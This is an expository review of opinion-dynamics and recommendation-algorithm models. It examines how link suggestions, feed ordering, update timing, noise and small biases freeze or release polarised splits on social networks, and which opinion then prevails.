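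When contacts changed rarely and people required only modest agreement, everyone settled on one opinion. When contacts changed often and people required a high level of agreement, the network separated into two halves. When contacts changed often but people required a more moderate level of agreement, two large opposing camps formed and froze with links still running between them. People stopped cutting links once they had enough allies.

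If the camps still have links to each other, a platform might release the split by showing more posts across those links. If they have none, changing how the feed ranks posts from followed accounts cannot help, and the platform would have to add exposure through suggestions or posts from strangers.

### What kind of account does the platform suggest?

Platforms usually explain their suggestions by pointing to shared contacts and common interests, according to *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026). Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) showed in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* that suggesting friends of friends can increase polarisation even though it doesn't use anyone's opinion. Linking people with many mutual contacts creates well-defined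 communities, whose opinions can then diverge.

Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, tested friend-of-a-friend suggestions under the voter rule, with 100 users and 500 runs for each setting. Users sometimes copied a neighbour's opinion and sometimes replaced a contact with someone who shared their own. When they could choose new contacts from the whole network and changed contacts often, the network usually separated into two large camps. When they could choose only friends of friends, it broke into many small like-minded groups and left some users with no contacts. On tightly clustered networks, a typical group contained about 8% of the population.

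Dantas Franco and colleagues found that suggestions based on mutual contacts can also keep a network from splitting. In their model, opinions lie on a continuous scale and move with the average influence of a user's contacts. At each step, every user accepts one suggestion, based on both similarity of opinion and the number of mutual contacts, and drops an existing contact at random. Without similarity-based suggestions, everyone would end up on the same side.

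Suggestions that relied strongly on either similar opinions or mutual contacts split the population. Those based mainly on opinion produced two disconnected groups of roughly equal size. Those based mainly on mutual contacts produced one dominant group and many small opposing ones, although it took a stronger preference for similarity to break up the network. The most moderate outcome came from combining a strong preference for similar opinions with a weak preference for people with mutual contacts. This kept the network connected and made opinions less extreme, while both sides survived.

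The two models' results appear to conflict because the models use different rules for suggestions. In Veider and colleagues' model, users accept only friends of friends who already agree with them. In Dantas Franco and colleagues' mixture, a mutual contact can introduce two people who disagree. "People you may know" suggestions could therefore divide a network or connect it, depending on whether the platform also filters them by opinion. Both models probably exaggerate the speed of these changes, since real users ignore many suggestions.

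Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, compared suggestions based on the opinions in posts with suggestions based on mutual contacts, and tracked the order of events. They simulated 500 users who followed an average of 15 accounts and held opinions between −1 and 1. Users shifted their opinions towards posts within 0.45 of their own and ignored the rest. They could also unfollow an account that had posted something outside this range and instead follow the author of a recommended post they agreed with.

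When users changed their opinions and their contacts at comparable rates, content-based suggestions tended to split the network before opinions had moved far apart. With suggestions based on mutual contacts, opinions more often diverged first. In the runs where the network split first, content-based suggestions led users to replace contacts earlier and left 54% more closed triangles of accounts, which Zhao and colleagues treat as the smallest unit of an echo chamber. Measuring only disagreement would miss the early stage of this process, when users still hold similar opinions but have begun to lose contact.

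Without reposting, almost all of the runs that separated early still reached consensus, because opinions were close enough to converge. When users could repost what they agreed with, a substantial share ended in opposing camps. Reposting carried opinions further across the network, but it also kept local groups from merging. Among runs that reached consensus, content-based suggestions often prevented a temporary period of polarisation first.

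These results depend on the assumption that users completely ignore distant opinions, which the experiments on Facebook users did not support. If distant posts still attract people on a real platform, links between the camps would keep influencing users for longer than they do in Zhao and colleagues' model, and losing those links would matter more.

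## Does the order or timing of updates change the outcome?

A platform can change the timing of events without changing anyone's contacts. "Order" can refer to the sequence in which posts appear in a feed (post order), the sequence in which users reconsider their opinions (revision order), or how often each user reconsiders them (activity). A ranking rule sets post order directly, but it affects revision order and activity only by changing when people visit, for example through notifications.

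### Updating together or in turn

Suppose two linked users disagree and have no other neighbours. If both update at the same time, each adopts the other's old opinion, and they swap opinions forever. If one updates first, they agree, and the user who waited keeps her opinion. The endless swap also occurs in larger networks. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) gives the example of two opposed groups in which every link joins a member of one group to a member of the other.

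Goles and Olivos proved that nothing more complicated can happen. If everyone on a finite network with mutual links updates simultaneously by the majority rule, and tied users keep their opinions, the population ends either in a fixed state or in a cycle between two states. The proof, which Benjamini, Chan and colleagues (2014), in *Convergence, unanimity and disagreement in majority dynamics on unimodular graphs*, adapt to infinite networks, compares each user's opinion after a round with her neighbours' opinions before it. Let D_t be the number of disagreements in this comparison:

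D_t = number of ordered linked pairs (i, j) with s_i(t + 1) ≠ s_j(t).

Because links are mutual, we can swap i and j and write D_{t−1} as the number of pairs with s_i(t − 1) ≠ s_j(t). D_t is the same count with each user's opinion at t − 1 replaced by her opinion at t + 1, while her neighbours' opinions stay as they were at t. Her opinion at t + 1 is the majority among those neighbours, so if it differs from her opinion at t − 1, D falls. (Counting a tied user as her own neighbour handles ties.) D is a count, so it cannot fall forever, and eventually each user's opinion in every round is the same as it was two rounds earlier.

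If users update one at a time, such cycles cannot occur, by the earlier energy argument, and the population must end in a fixed state. Both timings have the same fixed states, because a state is fixed under either one when no user faces a majority against her.

The number of links also matters when everyone updates simultaneously. Benjamini and colleagues studied random networks of n people whose initial opinions were set by coin toss. When people had at least a large constant multiple of √n links, the probability that everyone agreed within four rounds was at least 40%. On random networks where everyone had four links, disagreement almost always lasted.

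Whether disagreement persists can depend on how many users update at once. In *Phase transition between synchronous and asynchronous updating algorithms*, Radicchi, Vilone and Meyer-Ortmanns arranged users in a ring and let a random fraction of them update together. A user whose two neighbours disagreed was tied, and always switched when updating. At a boundary such as + + − −, both middle users are tied. If one switches, the boundary moves by one place. If both switch, the pattern becomes + − + −, and three neighbouring pairs disagree instead of one. The ring reached agreement when up to about 41% of users updated together, but alternating disagreement persisted above that.

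Skorupa and Sznajd-Weron (2010), in *Phase diagram for a zero-temperature Glauber dynamics under partially synchronous updates*, put the limit at about two thirds instead, and argued that 41% is only where the elimination of boundaries begins to slow. If tied users switch with probability W, their estimate of the limit is

c = 2/(1 + 2W).

If tied users decide by coin toss, W = ½ and the limit reaches 100%. If they switch sometimes, but less than half the time, the ring reaches agreement no matter how many users update at once. Two thirds of a platform's users are unlikely to all read their feeds before any of them posts again, so permanent swapping is mostly an artefact of the simulation. *Asynchronous Majority Dynamics on Binomial Random Graphs* (2023) also treats one-at-a-time updating as the better description of human decisions.

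### The same start can end in a split or in unanimity

The order in which users revise their opinions matters more before opinions have frozen. The eight users are again in two groups of four, joined by a link between users 4 and 5. This time users 1 and 2 hold +1, everyone else holds −1, and users facing a tie keep their opinions.

- If user 3 updates first, she sees two neighbours at +1 and one at −1, so she switches to +1. User 4 then has three neighbours at +1 and one at −1, and she follows. The population freezes in the split state.
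- If user 1 updates first, she sees one neighbour at +1 and two at −1, so she switches to −1. User 2 is now alone and follows, and all eight hold −1.
- If all eight update together, they are unanimous after two rounds.

At the start only users 1, 2 and 3 have a majority against them, so a random order produces the split one time in three. Because the links and starting opinions are identical in every case, revision order alone can create or prevent a permanent split under the majority rule.

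The order of updates can also decide which opinion wins. *Minority Becomes Majority in Social Networks* (Auletta, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2014) proves that on every network except those with no links or nearly all possible links, some starting minority can grow to at least half the population if someone chooses who updates when. At most two chosen updates are enough, and after them any order leads to the same result. However, the minority found by the paper's method is only just short of half, and deciding whether one of less than a quarter could succeed is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. The paper also cites proofs that, on well-connected networks, the initial majority usually wins if nobody chooses the starting opinions and the update order. The danger comes from an organiser who knows which few people to prompt, for example with a well-timed notification.

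Differences in how often people update can have a similar effect without any organiser. Suppose a creator who holds −1 has mutual links with ten followers who hold +1 and have no other links. A follower who updates adopts the creator's opinion. The creator switches only if more than half her followers still hold +1 when she updates. If all eleven update equally often and in random order, her opinion takes over with probability 6/11, or 55%. This falls to 32% if she updates twice as often as each follower, and rises to 73% if she updates half as often. Updating less often gives her followers more time to adopt her opinion before she reconsiders, so in this example, notifications that bring popular creators back more often would reduce their influence.

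### Users who settle into their opinions

Under the voter rule, standard changes of timing affect little except speed. *Timing interactions in social simulations* (Fernández-Gracia, Eguíluz and San Miguel, 2013) compared three schedules on networks where everyone is linked to everyone else. Agreement among N users takes N/2 updates per person in random order, while the characteristic time was about 0.23N in a fixed order and about 0.9N when everyone updated together. *Asynchronous 3-Majority Dynamics with Many Opinions* (2024) cites upper bounds with the same linear scaling per person. These are on the order of N rounds if all users update together, or N² single updates if they update one at a time, which is again N per person.

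The result changes when a user's chance of updating depends on her own history. In *Update rules and interevent time distributions* (2011), the same three physicists gave each user a clock, τ, and let her update at each step with probability 1/τ, so a user whose clock reads 100 has a 1% chance of updating. They tried one clock that restarted whenever the user interacted with a neighbour, even if she kept her opinion, and another that restarted only when she changed her opinion. With the second clock, users became less likely to update the longer they had held an opinion.

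When the clock restarted at every interaction, the dynamics were much slower, but large populations still did not order. The share of links between people who disagreed stayed on a plateau, as it does under standard timing. When the clock restarted only on a change of opinion, groups of like-minded users grew and the population moved towards unanimity.

Copying a random neighbour stops being neutral between the two opinions when one side updates more often than the other. This happens if users are more likely to update soon after switching opinion. Minority users meet more opposing neighbours, so they switch more often, which makes them update more often still. Suppose that 60% of users hold +1, and that in each step 15% of minority users and 10% of majority users update. Then 3.6% of the population switches to +1 in each step and only 2.4% switches away, so the majority grows even though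 each user still copies one neighbour at random.

On a grid, this kind of clock concentrates updates along the boundaries between groups, and the boundaries straighten and shrink much as they do under the majority rule. On other networks, how fast disagreement falls depends on the number of links. When everyone was linked to everyone else, disagreement fell roughly in proportion to 1/t, so it halved each time the elapsed time doubled. On random networks with an average of six links, it fell only as about t^(−0.25), so the elapsed time had to grow about sixteenfold for disagreement to halve. The time to complete agreement has no finite average, because a few runs take extremely long. Fernández-Gracia and colleagues note that Stark and colleagues, using a similar clock, found that slowing individuals down could make the population agree sooner.

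None of these simulations used two communities, where the same feedback might have the opposite effect. Suppose r = 0.2 and, in each community, people who hold the local majority opinion update half as often as dissenters. Switches in the two directions then balance at a stable split, with about 84% of each community on its own side. If everyone updated equally often, plain copying would dissolve that split. The 84% is only a rough guide, because a real clock would not keep the ratio at exactly one half. Still, habits that lead a mixed population to agree could keep two communities polarised. The earlier rule that inattention only slows the process holds only if inattention is unrelated to how long people have held their opinions.

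### Bursts and chance meetings

People also communicate in bursts, with many messages close together and then long gaps. Takaguchi and Masuda (2010), in *Voter model with non-Poissonian interevent intervals*, gave each link its own random schedule and compared bursty waiting times with memoryless ones of the same average length. On a ring, agreement took about 1.8 times as long with moderately bursty timing as with memoryless timing. With burstier timing, the average time kept rising as they added more runs, which fits their calculation that the true average is infinite.

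Near the end of a run on a ring, only two boundaries between opinions remain, so agreement depends on a contact across one of two links. If contacts are bursty, a link that has been inactive for a long time will probably stay inactive for longer, which delays agreement. On a network with many links, another disagreeing pair will soon make contact. The delay almost disappeared when everyone was linked to everyone else.

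The slowdown from bursty timing returned when each user, rather than each link, had a schedule. In a fully linked population of 200, agreement took about 135 time units with memoryless schedules and 38,400 with very bursty ones. A user cannot change her opinion while she is away, however many neighbours she has, so very long absences delay agreement. On a platform, link schedules correspond to notifications that prompt one exchange between two people, while user schedules correspond to notifications that bring a user back to her whole feed. Burstiness did not freeze the population in either version.

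Timing can change the final state if users ignore opinions far from their own. Models that assume this, such as Zhao and colleagues', are called bounded-confidence models, and the distance beyond which users stop responding is the confidence bound. Suppose three users hold opinions of 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6, and the bound is 0.3. If the middle user first moves halfway towards the lowest, she reaches 0.225. She is then 0.375 from the highest, so those two stop responding to each other. If the two outer users each move halfway towards her first, they reach 0.225 and 0.475. All three are then within the bound of each other and can go on to agree.

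Chu and Porter (2024), in *Bounded-confidence opinion models with random-time interactions*, tested such timing effects. When one random clock set the times of all interactions, the distribution of waits between interactions affected how quickly opinions settled but not the expected final state. They then gave each pair its own clock and ran 1,000 simulations per setting on networks of 50 people, including two-community networks with link probabilities of 0.8 within communities and 0.2 between them. Waits with memory changed the speed of convergence. With a bound of 0.4, nearly all runs reached consensus, but at 0.3 the final amount of agreement also depended on the distribution of waits. In the three-user example, a single move by the middle user breaks contact at a bound of 0.3 but not at 0.4. As with Zhao and colleagues' results, the effect may be weaker on real platforms if distant opinions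 still attract people.

### Newest first, oldest first or most agreeable first

In *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation*, Perra and Rocha compared ways of choosing which posts users see. They simulated 100,000 users on five networks. One had hubs, one was a square grid, and three began as rings in which each user had six links, before none, 1% or all of the links were rewired at random. An active user first posted her opinion to all her friends. She then read up to 20 posts, drawn from those left in her feed and those that had arrived since her last visit, and adopted each opinion with a probability equal to its share of the posts she read, which is equivalent to copying one of them at random.

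The feed chose the 20 posts at random, oldest first, newest first, or by putting those that matched the user's current opinion first. From an even start, the overall split stayed near 50–50 under all four methods, although one of them is an exception in Davidson and Ye's account. From a 20–80 start, random selection and both time orders kept the minority at about 20%. Putting matching posts first cut the minority to 6% on the fully rewired ring, 8% on the network with hubs and 9% on the others, mostly within 200 steps.

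The starting balance matters because sorting helps whichever side is already larger, as the similarity filter does under plain copying. In one example, 30 posts are waiting and the feed shows each user 20, starting with those she agrees with. If 24 posts support +1 and six support −1, a user at +1 sees only posts for +1 and cannot switch. A user at −1 sees six posts for her own side and 14 against it, so she switches with probability 0.7. The minority therefore loses members and gains none. If there are 15 posts on each side, every user sees 15 agreeable posts and five opposing ones, and equal numbers switch in each direction.

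Separation can grow even when the total number of users holding each opinion stays stable. On the ring networks where friends tend to share friends, like-minded neighbourhoods formed from an even split of opinion, most strongly when agreeable posts came first. From the 20–80 start, neighbourhoods of minority supporters became about a hundred times as common as at the beginning, compared with about six times on the square grid. When the feed showed only five posts, random and newest-first selection produced more separation on these clustered networks than agreeable-first selection did. Under agreeable-first selection, a user who disagreed with most of her friends kept seeing the few who agreed with her in this short feed, so she kept her opinion and prevented her neighbourhood from becoming uniform.

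Perra and Rocha's result for time order assumes that how often people post is unrelated to what they think, which may not hold in real feeds. Under this assumption, the newest 20 posts from a user's friends are a fair sample of those friends' opinions. They obtained similar results whether activity varied widely between users or was the same for everyone. But if one side posts more often, as in the earlier example of daily and weekly posters, a newest-first feed favours that side.

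*Opinion Formation in Online Public Debates Structured in Information Cascades* (2023) compares three ways of ordering the comments under a single post: newest first, most liked first and most replied-to first. It simulates 100 users, with 15 on the left, 15 on the right and 70 neutral, and the post takes the left's side. Each time a neutral user reads a partisan item, she adopts its opinion with probability 0.1. Partisans never change their opinions.

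The left usually won, because everyone read the post first. Extra likes never produced a draw, but the right could draw level by replying more often to left-wing comments. In the most favourable conditions, the chance of such a reply had to rise from 5% to about 30% when comments were ranked newest first, or about 45% when they were ranked by likes. Ranking by replies made this tactic less effective, because each reply moved the left-wing comment it criticised further up the page.

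These effects were larger when people read more. Under the tighter limit on attention, 86% of visits would end after the post itself, so ranking could affect only the few that continued. Because partisans never change, every run ended with two opposing camps. Ranking changed the camps' sizes but could not create or remove the division.

In the same model, order alone has a small effect. A neutral user who reads a left-wing item and then a right-wing one joins the left with probability 0.10 and the right with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, because she ignores the second item if the first has persuaded her. Reversing the items gives the right the same advantage.

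### Can order alone freeze or release a split?

Under the majority rule, changing the order or timing of updates cannot release a split that has already frozen. Whether users update together, in turn or in bursts, none of them ever faces a majority against her opinion, so none of them switches. Timing affects the outcome only before the split freezes, while some users could still go either way.

For best-of-three, the threshold between two large communities is 12.5% of posts from the other community, whether users update in turn or all together. When users take turns, a small shared disturbance to the split grows at a rate proportional to f′(x) − 1, so it changes from shrinking to growing at f′(x) = 1, as it does when everyone updates together. Timing doesn't move the threshold for larger odd samples either.

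This agreement depends on users moving toward the opinions they see. Suppose they instead adopt the less common opinion in their sample, an extreme form of contrariness. If they take turns, any lead tends to shrink, and *The Minority Dynamics and the Power of Synchronicity* (2023) proves that consensus can take exponentially long when opinions start evenly split. If they all update together, they overshoot, and the majority changes sides every round by a growing margin until one opinion has almost vanished.

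Under the voter rule, neither the order in which people update their opinions nor bursts of updates can freeze a split permanently, but a split may last a long time if people become less active as they settle into their opinions. The order of posts has no effect in Perra and Rocha's model if each user reads the same posts either way, because only the share of each opinion among those posts counts. Switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one rarely meets that condition, because users stop scrolling at some point and the switch changes which posts they see before then. To isolate the effect of order, a platform would have to show each user the same posts in a different sequence and make sure the user read them all.

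## What releases a frozen split, and which side then wins?

Changing the timing cannot release a split that the majority rule has frozen. Only noise, a tilt towards one opinion, or a feed that shows users more of the other community can do so. These work at very different speeds, and a tilt too weak to speed up release noticeably can still determine which opinion survives.

### Escape over an energy barrier

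*Ising model on clustered networks* (Baldassarri, Gallo and colleagues, 2022) analyses how long a population stays in one state when noise is low. The network has two communities of n users. Each user has a link of strength 1 to everyone in her own community and a link of strength ε to one counterpart in the other. At each step, one randomly chosen user switches opinion if this would not raise the energy, and otherwise switches with probability e^(−ΔE/T).

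Suppose the first community holds +1 and the second holds −1. If k members of the second community switch, they now disagree with the n − k members who have not, and each of these k(n − k) disagreements adds 2 to the energy. Each switcher also comes to agree with her counterpart, which removes 2ε. The energy has therefore risen by

2k(n − k) − 2εk.

The rise is greatest when about half the community has switched. For even n, the barrier out of the split is

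n²/2 − εn.

For two communities of 100, making the cross-links ten times as strong, from ε = 0.1 to ε = 1, lowers the barrier by less than 2%, from 4,990 to 4,900. The waiting time grows as e^(barrier/T), and at T = 10 this factor falls from about 10^217 to about 10^213. The many routes over the barrier shorten both waits, but both are still far longer than any platform will last.

As noise approaches zero, the waiting time for an escape becomes memoryless, so a split that has lasted ten years is no closer to ending than a new one. The easiest way for a split to end is for one community to stay unanimous while the other becomes evenly divided and then converts.

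### Why attention matters more than the number of links

The cross-links have little effect because each user has 99 contacts in her own community and only one outside it. Even at ε = 1, the other community accounts for 1% of the influence on her. The barrier also grows as n² because each new member adds to the total influence on everyone else, whereas a real user has limited time to read.

Suppose instead that each user's attention adds up to 1, and that she gives a share c of it to the other community. Each link inside her community then has a strength of about (1 − c)/n, and the same calculation gives a barrier of

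n(1 − 2c)² / (2(1 − c)).

The barrier now grows in proportion to n. The waiting time is still exponential in community size, but cross-exposure has a much larger effect.

| Share of attention given to the other community | Barrier for n = 100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
| 5% | 42.6 |
| 10% | 35.6 |
| 20% | 22.5 |
| 30% | 11.4 |
| 40% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 0 |

These barriers are not comparable with 4,990 because the unit of influence is different. Raising the share from 5% to 20% nearly halves the barrier. The barrier disappears at 50%, where the majority rule stops supporting the split.

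Stripes on a square grid are easier to escape because their energy barrier is fixed at 4. Spirin and colleagues estimate the time to leave a striped state as L³e^(4/T) for a grid with L users on each side, so the wait grows with the population, but not exponentially.

All of these estimates assume that users change their minds one at a time. A scandal or an election result can move many people at once, and an event that switched more than half of one community would carry it over the barrier in a single step. Muslim (2026), in *Topology-dependent criticality in triplet majority-rule dynamics with collective reversal on quenched networks*, studied a small-scale version of such shocks. In this model, groups of three normally adopt their majority opinion, but a unanimous group sometimes reverses its opinion together. The equations imply that in a fully mixed population, neither opinion can keep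 a majority once unanimous groups reverse more than a third of the times they are selected. On fixed networks, a lower reversal rate was enough to prevent a lasting majority, especially where a user's friends tended to know one another.

### When the split is the state with the lowest energy

If the cross-links repel (ε is negative), the split becomes the stable state and unanimity the metastable one, as in the eight-user example. With n = 100 and ε = −1, the barrier is 5,100 out of the split and 4,900 out of unanimity, so noise leads a united population towards the split.

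A tilt, meaning a push towards +1 with strength h in the same units as a link, can reverse this. When a split population becomes unanimous at +1, n users switch opinion, which lowers the energy by 2h each, while n repelling links raise it by 2|ε| each. Unanimity at +1 therefore has the lowest energy if h is greater than |ε|, and the split does if h is smaller. If contact between two communities does repel them, a platform could unite them by pushing one opinion but not by adding contact.

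Private convictions can also make the split stable. In *Metastable opinion dynamics with hidden preferences*, Baldassarri, Jacquier and Zocca (2026) gave each user a fixed private preference for +1, −1 or neither, and a public opinion that can change. The users occupy a square grid whose opposite edges are joined. One vertical strip of users prefers +1, another at least as wide prefers −1, and neutral users fill the two strips between them. A parameter α sets the strength of social influence. If all four of a user's neighbours agree, their combined pull is 2α times that of her own preference.

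In the model, α is at least 2, so any user who faces three opponents and one ally adopts the opponents' opinion, whatever she privately prefers. Even so, the split has the lowest energy as long as α is smaller than the number of columns in the narrower committed strip. Unanimity would remove the two boundaries between the opinions, but everyone in one strip would have to go against her preference. If the strip is wide enough, this raises the energy by more than removing the boundaries lowers it. The energy is the same wherever the boundaries lie among the neutral users, so these users may change sides while the split persists.

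Unanimity can break down easily in this case. With α = 3, only seven neighbouring users need to express the opinion they privately prefer before their group can grow without the energy rising any higher. The energy barrier is 2α² + 2α − 2, or 22, regardless of the size of the grid. When α is larger than the width of both strips, unanimity has the lowest energy instead, and the opinion of the wider strip prevails, even if that strip is wider by only one column of committed users.

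### Random behaviour and random posts

People who propose "more randomness" as a remedy for polarisation may mean noise, which is random behaviour by users, or random posts, which are a change to the feed. With random posts, a larger share of what a user sees comes from the other community, but she still responds to it by the usual rule.

Consider two equal communities where 4.8% of the posts a user sees come from the other side (r = 0.05). If the platform draws a share u of the feed at random from everyone, half of those random posts come from the other community. The total share from across becomes

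0.048(1 − u) + 0.5u.

Under best-of-three, the split dissolves above 12.5%, which requires u to be about 17%. Under best-of-five, the threshold is 18.1%, which requires u to be about 29%. Best-of-seven requires u to be about 37%. If users follow the majority of everything they see, the split stays frozen until the whole feed is random. For such users, making 17% of the feed random would lower the energy barrier by about a quarter, so release would still depend on noise.

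Enough noise can also dissolve the split without a long wait. Suppose users weigh three posts but decide a share z of their updates by tossing a coin. The stability test used for the earlier thresholds shows that the split breaks down when z exceeds about 23%. The population then leans towards one opinion, but that opinion reaches at most about 82% of users because the coin tosses continue. When z exceeds one third, neither opinion can keep a majority, and both communities end up evenly mixed. Noise strong enough to end the split therefore always leaves a substantial minority, whereas random posts can lead to unanimity.

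*Depolarization of echo chambers by random dynamical nudge* (2021) compares two kinds of random exposure in a model where opinions lie on a continuous scale. When users interacted with random others, the most active users pulled everyone towards one side. When each user received a signal based on a random sample of opinions, opinions became more neutral, but not fully neutral, and users formed more diverse connections. Random contacts may therefore replace two camps with one, while random samples of opinion can moderate both. The two-opinion model cannot represent this moderation.

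### An experiment with random peers

*Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks* (Proma, Baten and colleagues, 2024) tested random exposure on 163 people recruited online. In each of five rounds, participants used a seven-point scale to rate a statement about spending money to mitigate climate change, and explained their rating. They then read three other participants' answers, could revise their own, and chose three people to follow.

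In the "similar" condition, participants first saw people with similar ratings, then people they had chosen from recommendations of those with similar answers. In the "randomised" condition, all three peers were random in the first round. In later rounds, participants saw one peer they had chosen and two random ones.

Participants revised their ratings 22.9% of the time in the similar condition and 27.4% in the randomised one, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they revised, they tended to move towards their peers. Participants who started further from their peers' average tended to make larger revisions, and this correlation was about the same in the similar condition (0.34) as in the randomised one (0.31). This is further evidence that people can move towards opinions unlike their own.

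The randomised condition had a clearer effect on whom people followed. The people they chose were on average 1.55 points away on the scale, compared with 1.20 in the similar condition. But those they did not choose were 2.10 points away, so they still preferred similar people. Much of the difference between the conditions probably reflects the wider range of people on offer rather than greater openness to disagreement.

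*Can Randomness Fix Social Media?*, the ROC HCI group's own account, describes users as becoming "more open to differing views" when recommendations include more randomness, and the University of Rochester presents echo chambers as partly a design choice. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that random recommendations slightly broadened people's choice of contacts over about an hour. It did not start with two opposed communities, so it could not test whether randomness releases a split. It also made two thirds of the peers random after the first round, far more than the 17% that best-of-three requires in the example above.

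### Small advantages decide the winner

If the communities are the same size and nothing favours either opinion, each opinion is equally likely to take over after a release. This is symmetry breaking, and a very slight asymmetry can determine the winner in advance.

In the clustered network, a tilt of strength h towards +1 lowers the barrier for the −1 community to convert by hn and raises the barrier for the +1 community by the same amount. With n = 100, ε = 0.1 and h = 0.1, the barrier is 4,980 for the −1 community and 5,000 for the +1 community. This tilt is a tenth as strong as a single contact inside the community, and it lowers the −1 community's barrier by only 0.2%. But the difference of 20 between the barriers makes +1 about seven times as likely to win as −1 at T = 10, and about 55 times as likely at T = 5. A platform that applied such a tilt would barely speed up the release, but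 it would largely determine which opinion wins.

Size also affects which community converts. If one community has 90 members and the other 100, the barriers inside them are 4,050 and 5,000 before counting the cross-links, so at low noise the smaller one almost always converts. Random posts add to its disadvantage. If the communities have 1,000 and 3,000 members, three quarters of the random posts come from the larger one, so each extra percentage point of random posts reduces the share of posts members see from their own community more in the smaller community than in the larger one.

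On a square grid, the effect of a weak tilt depends on when it begins. Spirin and colleagues show that under the majority rule, any tilt, however weak, breaks ties in favour of one opinion. Corners on the boundary can then move in only one direction, so each group of favoured users expands to fill a rectangle. Overlapping rectangles merge, and the process repeats. On a very large grid, the favoured opinion takes over from any fixed starting share, even a tiny one. In three dimensions, the tilt must exceed a threshold to guarantee this takeover.

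Without noise, a weak tilt cannot move the straight boundary between two stripes that have already frozen. A user beside the boundary has three neighbours who agree with her and one who disagrees, so she switches only if the tilt is worth more than two neighbours (h > 2). A weaker tilt would have prevented the stripes if it had been present from the start.

### Unequal filters

In *Opinion formation on social networks with algorithmic bias*, Peralta, Kertész and Iñiguez (2021) extended the similarity filter so that it could hide more disagreement from one side than from the other. Users mostly copied one neighbour at a time, with noise of 0.01, and about one link in ten led to the other community. The filter hid 80% of opposing neighbours on average.

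In their simulations, the split lasted only if the filter rates for the two sides differed by less than about 0.02. Hiding 81.5% of opponents from supporters of one opinion and 78.5% from supporters of the other would therefore end it. In their equations, which assume a very large number of links per user, the limit is between 0.04 and 0.05. If the gap is larger still, only one consensus is possible, and the platform can "select and control" the final opinion.

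The effect may take a long time to appear. When the gap between the filter rates is just above the limit, the population stays near the old split for a while before it collapses. This delay is proportional to one over the square root of the distance from the limit, so a gap four times closer to the limit doubles the delay. A platform that changed its filter and saw no effect after a few weeks could wrongly conclude that the change was harmless.

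Unequal filters can also preserve a split. When one community is larger or better connected, a filter that moderately favours the other community's opinion helps that community resist conversion. A platform could protect a minority view this way, but it would also make the division more durable.

### The power of a few extra supporters

Even without a tilt, a small initial lead can decide the result in a population that has no separate communities. Tran and Vu proved this in *Reaching a Consensus on Random Networks* (2019) for a network in which each pair of people has a 50% chance of being linked and everyone updates at the same time by majority rule. If six people in an evenly divided population switch sides before the process begins, their new side wins with at least 93% probability, even if the population is very large.

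Later work reduced the lead required. Berkowitz and Devlin showed in *Central Limit Theorem for Majority Dynamics* (2020) that a side with three more supporters than the other has at least a 51% chance of winning. Sah and Sawhney proved in *Majority Dynamics* (2021) that even one extra supporter raises the chance above one half by an amount that does not vanish as the population grows.

A few people can matter so much because each round of majority voting amplifies a lead. If everyone has d links, one round multiplies a small lead by roughly √d. Among a million people who are each linked to about half a million others, this factor is several hundred.

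Sparser networks amplify a lead less and require a larger one. *The "Power of Few" Phenomenon* (2023) extends the result to networks where each pair of people is linked with probability p, if the lead is at least 20/p. With a million people and p = 0.01, that is a lead of 2,000, or a split of 50.1% to 49.9%.

In *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs*, Goel and Sah (2026) start with one opinion ahead by on the order of √N people, the lead that typically results when N people choose sides by coin toss. They prove that this opinion almost certainly becomes unanimous within a fixed number of rounds if the average number of links per person grows at least as fast as some fixed power of N. If it grows as the cube root of N, eight rounds are enough. A million people with 100 links each match the cube-root case, although the theorem is about the limit of very large populations.

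On a real platform, communities, convictions and repeated exposure to the same friends all interfere with this amplification, so these results do not mean that six people can swing one. The results also assume that initial opinions are unrelated to the pattern of links. They apply most closely after a split has become unstable. For example, if a feed change raises the share of posts from the other community to 15% in two equal communities under best-of-three, a small lead that both communities share grows by about 29% per round near the old balance. An advantage of 0.05 percentage points reaches 10 points in about 21 rounds.

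### A 0.1% advantage under the voter rule

The effect of a persistent tilt is clearest under the voter rule, because without a tilt an opinion's chance of winning equals its initial share. Suppose 10,000 fully mixed users start evenly divided. Whenever users with different opinions meet, a switch to the favoured opinion is 0.1% more likely than a switch away from it.

The number of users who hold the favoured opinion then follows a random walk with steps of one, and upward steps are 1.001 times as likely as downward ones. If i of N users hold it at the start, the standard formula for such a walk gives the probability that it takes over:

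(1 − 1.001^(−i)) / (1 − 1.001^(−N)).

If 5,000 of 10,000 users hold the favoured opinion at the start (i = 5,000, N = 10,000), it wins 99.3% of the time. If only 10% hold it, it still wins 63% of the time. Chance matters less in a larger population. With an even start, the same advantage gives the favoured opinion a 62% chance of winning among 1,000 users and makes its victory practically certain among 100,000.

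Mullick and Sen (2024), in *Social Influence and Consensus Building*, found the same sensitivity in a model where each user responds to a group of others and supporters of one opinion carry more weight. In a large population, any difference in weight determined which opinion won. A difference in weight also made consensus much faster, because the time required grew with the logarithm of the population instead of in proportion to it.

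Users who weigh several posts can resist a small tilt once they agree. *Phase Transition of the k-Majority Dynamics in Biased Communication Models* finds a critical bias of one ninth under best-of-three. An outside agent that falsifies more than one ninth of the posts users sample quickly overturns a unanimous population, but below that share the majority lasts for an extremely long time. A 1% tilt could therefore decide the winner while opinion is evenly balanced, and reversing the tilt afterwards could not undo the result.

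### Is a lasting split worse than a consensus the platform can steer?

Unanimity has the lowest energy in the basic model, but it is not necessarily the best outcome for the people involved. When releasing a frozen split leads to unanimity, one side's opinion disappears, and which side loses may depend on an advantage too small for anyone to notice.

A frozen split offers some protection against this, because both opinions persist and a tilt that would easily decide the outcome in a balanced population may leave the split unchanged. If the disagreement is about values, such as how heavily to tax fuel, it's hard to see why a consensus produced by a 0.1% difference in ranking would be an improvement. The company could produce that difference deliberately or by accident.

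But the platform may equally have created the split. If a similarity filter did so, leaving the split in place preserves the effect of an earlier ranking decision. On factual questions, a permanent split also leaves at least one community wrong, with little chance of hearing enough from the other to correct itself. Consensus on the better-supported answer would then be valuable, but nothing in these models makes the correct opinion more likely to win.

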